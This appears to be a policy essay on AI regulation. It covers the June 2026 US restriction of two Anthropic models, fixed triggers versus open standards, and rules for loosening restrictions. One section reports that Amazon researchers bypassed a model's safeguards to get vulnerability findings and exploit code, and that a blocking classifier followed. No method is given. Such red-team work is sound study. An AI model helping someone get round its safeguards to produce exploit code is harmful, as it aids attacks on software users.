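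Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible, and a court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary orders.

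The word "imminent" seems a bigger problem than the court. Just after a capability jump, officials may know that a model can do something dangerous but be unable to identify an attack about to happen. OpenAI's July breach would probably not have met the standard beforehand, and perhaps not even during it.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government has already used an emergency power against an AI model, although Congress had not designed it for that purpose.

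| Date | Event | Time from the order |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI | 10 days before |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 3 days before |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone | Same day |
| June 26 | Commerce allows selected US organizations to use Mythos 5 | 14 days after |
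| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the restrictions | 18 days after |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public | 19 days after |

The executive order set up a voluntary process. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says it told national security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. Developers could then give the government up to 30 days of early access. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* notes that a leaked earlier version had allowed 90 days. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the order explicitly ruled out its use to authorize mandatory licensing.

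Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use either model. The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

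#### The evidence behind the order

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no reason for the restrictions and applied "until further notice," according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

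Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments had not reviewed the order, because this kind of letter doesn't require it.

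Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports another complaint from the administration, that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes a more cynical explanation, that officials were using the law to punish a company they had been feuding with for almost a year. Outsiders can't easily rule out any of these explanations because the government hadn't stated a safety limit beforehand to compare with the evidence.

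The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long told companies that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. The Harvard Law Review also considers export-control law poorly suited to this use.

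#### What governed the loosening

Officials did not publish a test that Anthropic had to pass. The two sides talked every day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards, and reserved the right to change the terms "should circumstances change." Four days later, he withdrew the restrictions after an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The diversion risk here is that the models could end up being used for a foreign military's intelligence work.

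Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, although it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster reports of serious bypasses and computing power for joint research. Either the classifier or the promises may have been decisive, so another developer could not tell from this case which it would need.

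Nineteen days from restriction to return is very fast for a legal process, and it was possible because one department could act alone by sending a letter to a single company. The same features made the order blunt and hard to predict. Mayer Brown suggests a more general alternative, a published control that lists the technical features of worrying models and places them in a holding category for new items. Every developer would then know which models were covered. Under existing export rules, an entry in the holding category lapses after a year unless the government extends it or moves the item to a regular list.

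Since June, the process has become more regular but not more open. The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that even the range of models it covers was still unclear in October. There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking test secret, since developers could otherwise train on it, but that doesn't explain why the steps after a failed test should also be secret.

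### Fixed triggers or open standards

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, offers a way to measure how late a government is. The paper concerns robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, and mostly their effect on jobs. It divides the delay into three parts:

- observational lag, until the use of the technology and its effects become visible
- institutional lag, from a verified signal to a real response
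- distributive lag, from measurable effects on wages or employment to the arrival of help

The response time ends with a new enforceable duty, a formal review, a funded program or the delivery of help, but not with a public statement or a first consultation. By this standard, the executive order of June 2 was not yet a response for developers, but the letter of June 12 was. Liu would also measure coverage, because a government can react quickly to everything it sees and still miss most of what is happening.

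Liu wants governments to set triggers in advance. In an example about warehouses, which uses illustrative numbers, a review starts if the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% within a year while human hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. It also starts if one company's platform controls more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market. Until companies report such data regularly, governments would have to use rough substitutes, such as announcements of large projects and layoff notices.

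The first trigger is reactive because it applies only after workers have lost hours, while the second can apply before anyone is worse off. A law meant for capability jumps would need more triggers of the second kind, based on test results, because waiting for measured harm may mean acting too late.

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) consider how much evidence a government should wait for before acting. They argue that AI shares features with pandemics and financial crises, in which small failures can spread through connected systems. Strong action can therefore be more justified early, when officials know less, than later, when they know more but can no longer contain the problem. For example, a regulator might tighten safety standards after interim results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) without waiting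 for the final report.

Their reason is that the harm from delay often compounds, while the burden of acting early grows steadily. Suppose the final report is three months away. A risk that doubles every month will be eight times as large by then, whereas three months of extra guardrails are only three times the burden of one month. This depends on the risk spreading in that way, and Kolt and colleagues accept that regulators would have to check it case by case, especially how closely an AI system is connected to others.

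#### Can a law be future-proof?

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) argues that no law can foresee what AI will become, and that EU laws adapt badly when their predictions fail. He examined eight EU digital laws against 14 criteria. About three quarters require some data on their effects, but only one requires real-time monitoring. Six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that let officials skip a revision, and under all eight, only the European Commission can start one. He concludes that the laws can detect problems but are poorly equipped to respond to them.

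Schrepel recommends keeping basic principles in the main law and putting technical limits in secondary rules that officials can change faster. He also wants continuous machine-readable reporting and links between regulators so they can learn from each other. Under his proposal, national authorities, technical bodies and civil society would have the right to trigger a review once a measurement crosses a set level.

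Kolt and colleagues had already partly answered his complaint about vague triggers. They noticed the same vagueness in the AI Act and other frameworks, but think it isn't necessarily a defect. Detailed rules can't anticipate every situation, and an open standard lets a regulator act on evidence that nobody thought to list.

Schrepel is also too pessimistic about loosening rules. Article 7(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission remove a use from its high-risk list if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection, contrary to his claim that Article 7 only lets the Commission add uses.

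The EU has since loosened the Act's timetable too. The Commission proposed an amendment in November 2025, and lawmakers adopted it less than eight months later, in July 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment appeared in the official journal only nine days before the first of these duties would have begun, so companies had already had to prepare for the original deadline.

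The Commission had first proposed that the duties start a set time after technical standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but stay the same if the standards arrive early or AI advances faster than expected.

The June withdrawal shows the main risk of leaving everything to judgment, while fixed thresholds can go out of date or lead developers to stay just below them. A law could combine the two by fixing the trigger but leaving the response to the regulator's judgment. If a test result crossed the threshold, for example, the regulator would have 14 days to tighten the rules or publish its reasons for not doing so. It could still act when results were below the threshold.

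### Rules for loosening

A rule that tightens and loosens at the same threshold will keep changing when the measurement is close to that threshold. Suppose a regulator checks every month what share of test attacks gets past a developer's safeguards. The true share is 10%, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the rule uses a single limit of 10%, half of the results will fall on each side of it by chance.

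| Rule | Changes per year if the true share stays at 10% | Average wait to loosen after it falls to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten above 10%, loosen below 10% | 6 | 1 month |
| Tighten above 10%, loosen below 8% | 2.9 | 1.2 months |
| Tighten above 10%, loosen after two months in a row below 8% | 0.5 | 2.6 months |

All three rules tighten equally fast. The last one avoids most of the pointless changes, and a developer that really improves its safeguards waits only about a month and a half longer for the rule to loosen. Thermostats work the same way, switching the heating off at a slightly higher temperature than they switch it on. None of the AI laws and bills described above sets separate numerical levels for tightening and loosening.

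A fall in incidents doesn't show that a restriction has become unnecessary, because the restriction may be causing the fall. The regulator would get better evidence by testing the model without the restriction in an isolated environment, or by lifting the restriction for a small group first. Commerce did something like the latter on June 26, although it didn't say what result would lead to the next step.

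#### Minimum periods and expiry dates

The AI Act already combines a minimum period with a requirement for evidence. A developer whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and must give detailed new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months. The waiting period prevents constant appeals, but six months is a long time to leave a mistaken designation in place. Such a wait suits a designation based on careful study better than an emergency order based on three days of evidence.

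An emergency order needs a maximum period. US law, for example, lets the Securities and Exchange Commission suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days. An AI regulator could similarly be allowed to suspend a model for two weeks on preliminary evidence, after which it would have to publish its case or let the order lapse.

An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a rule will loosen. In February 2018, the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all chemical relatives of fentanyl for two years. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025. Congress may have been right, but the main effect of the original end date was that lawmakers had to keep voting on whether to extend the ban.

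Expiry dates can also end a rule that is still needed, because busy lawmakers may fail to renew it. They therefore seem safer for emergency restrictions than for basic duties such as incident reporting. Lawmakers can also put expiry dates on laws that limit regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early version of the federal legislation that would have overridden state AI laws for only three years. The states would have regained their powers if Congress did nothing.

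Bank regulators have tried tightening and loosening rules at different speeds. Under the international Basel III rules, they can make banks hold extra capital when lending is booming, usually with a year's notice, and lift the requirement immediately in a crisis. The Bank of England cut this requirement from 1% to zero in March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, and said it expected to keep it there for at least a year. AI rules should usually tighten quickly and loosen slowly instead, because a sudden jump in capability calls for fast restriction, and evidence that loosening is safe takes longer to gather.

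#### Stating the evidence in advance

Before Fable 5 returned to the public, Anthropic had begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic proposes scoring each bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right, since every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit.

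If such a scale had existed before June, the government and Anthropic could have argued about a score. Officials could also have said in advance which score would halt a model and what the developer would have to show to lift the halt. But the companies that wrote the scale would benefit from lenient scoring, so the government would need to set those thresholds itself and have its own staff repeat the tests.
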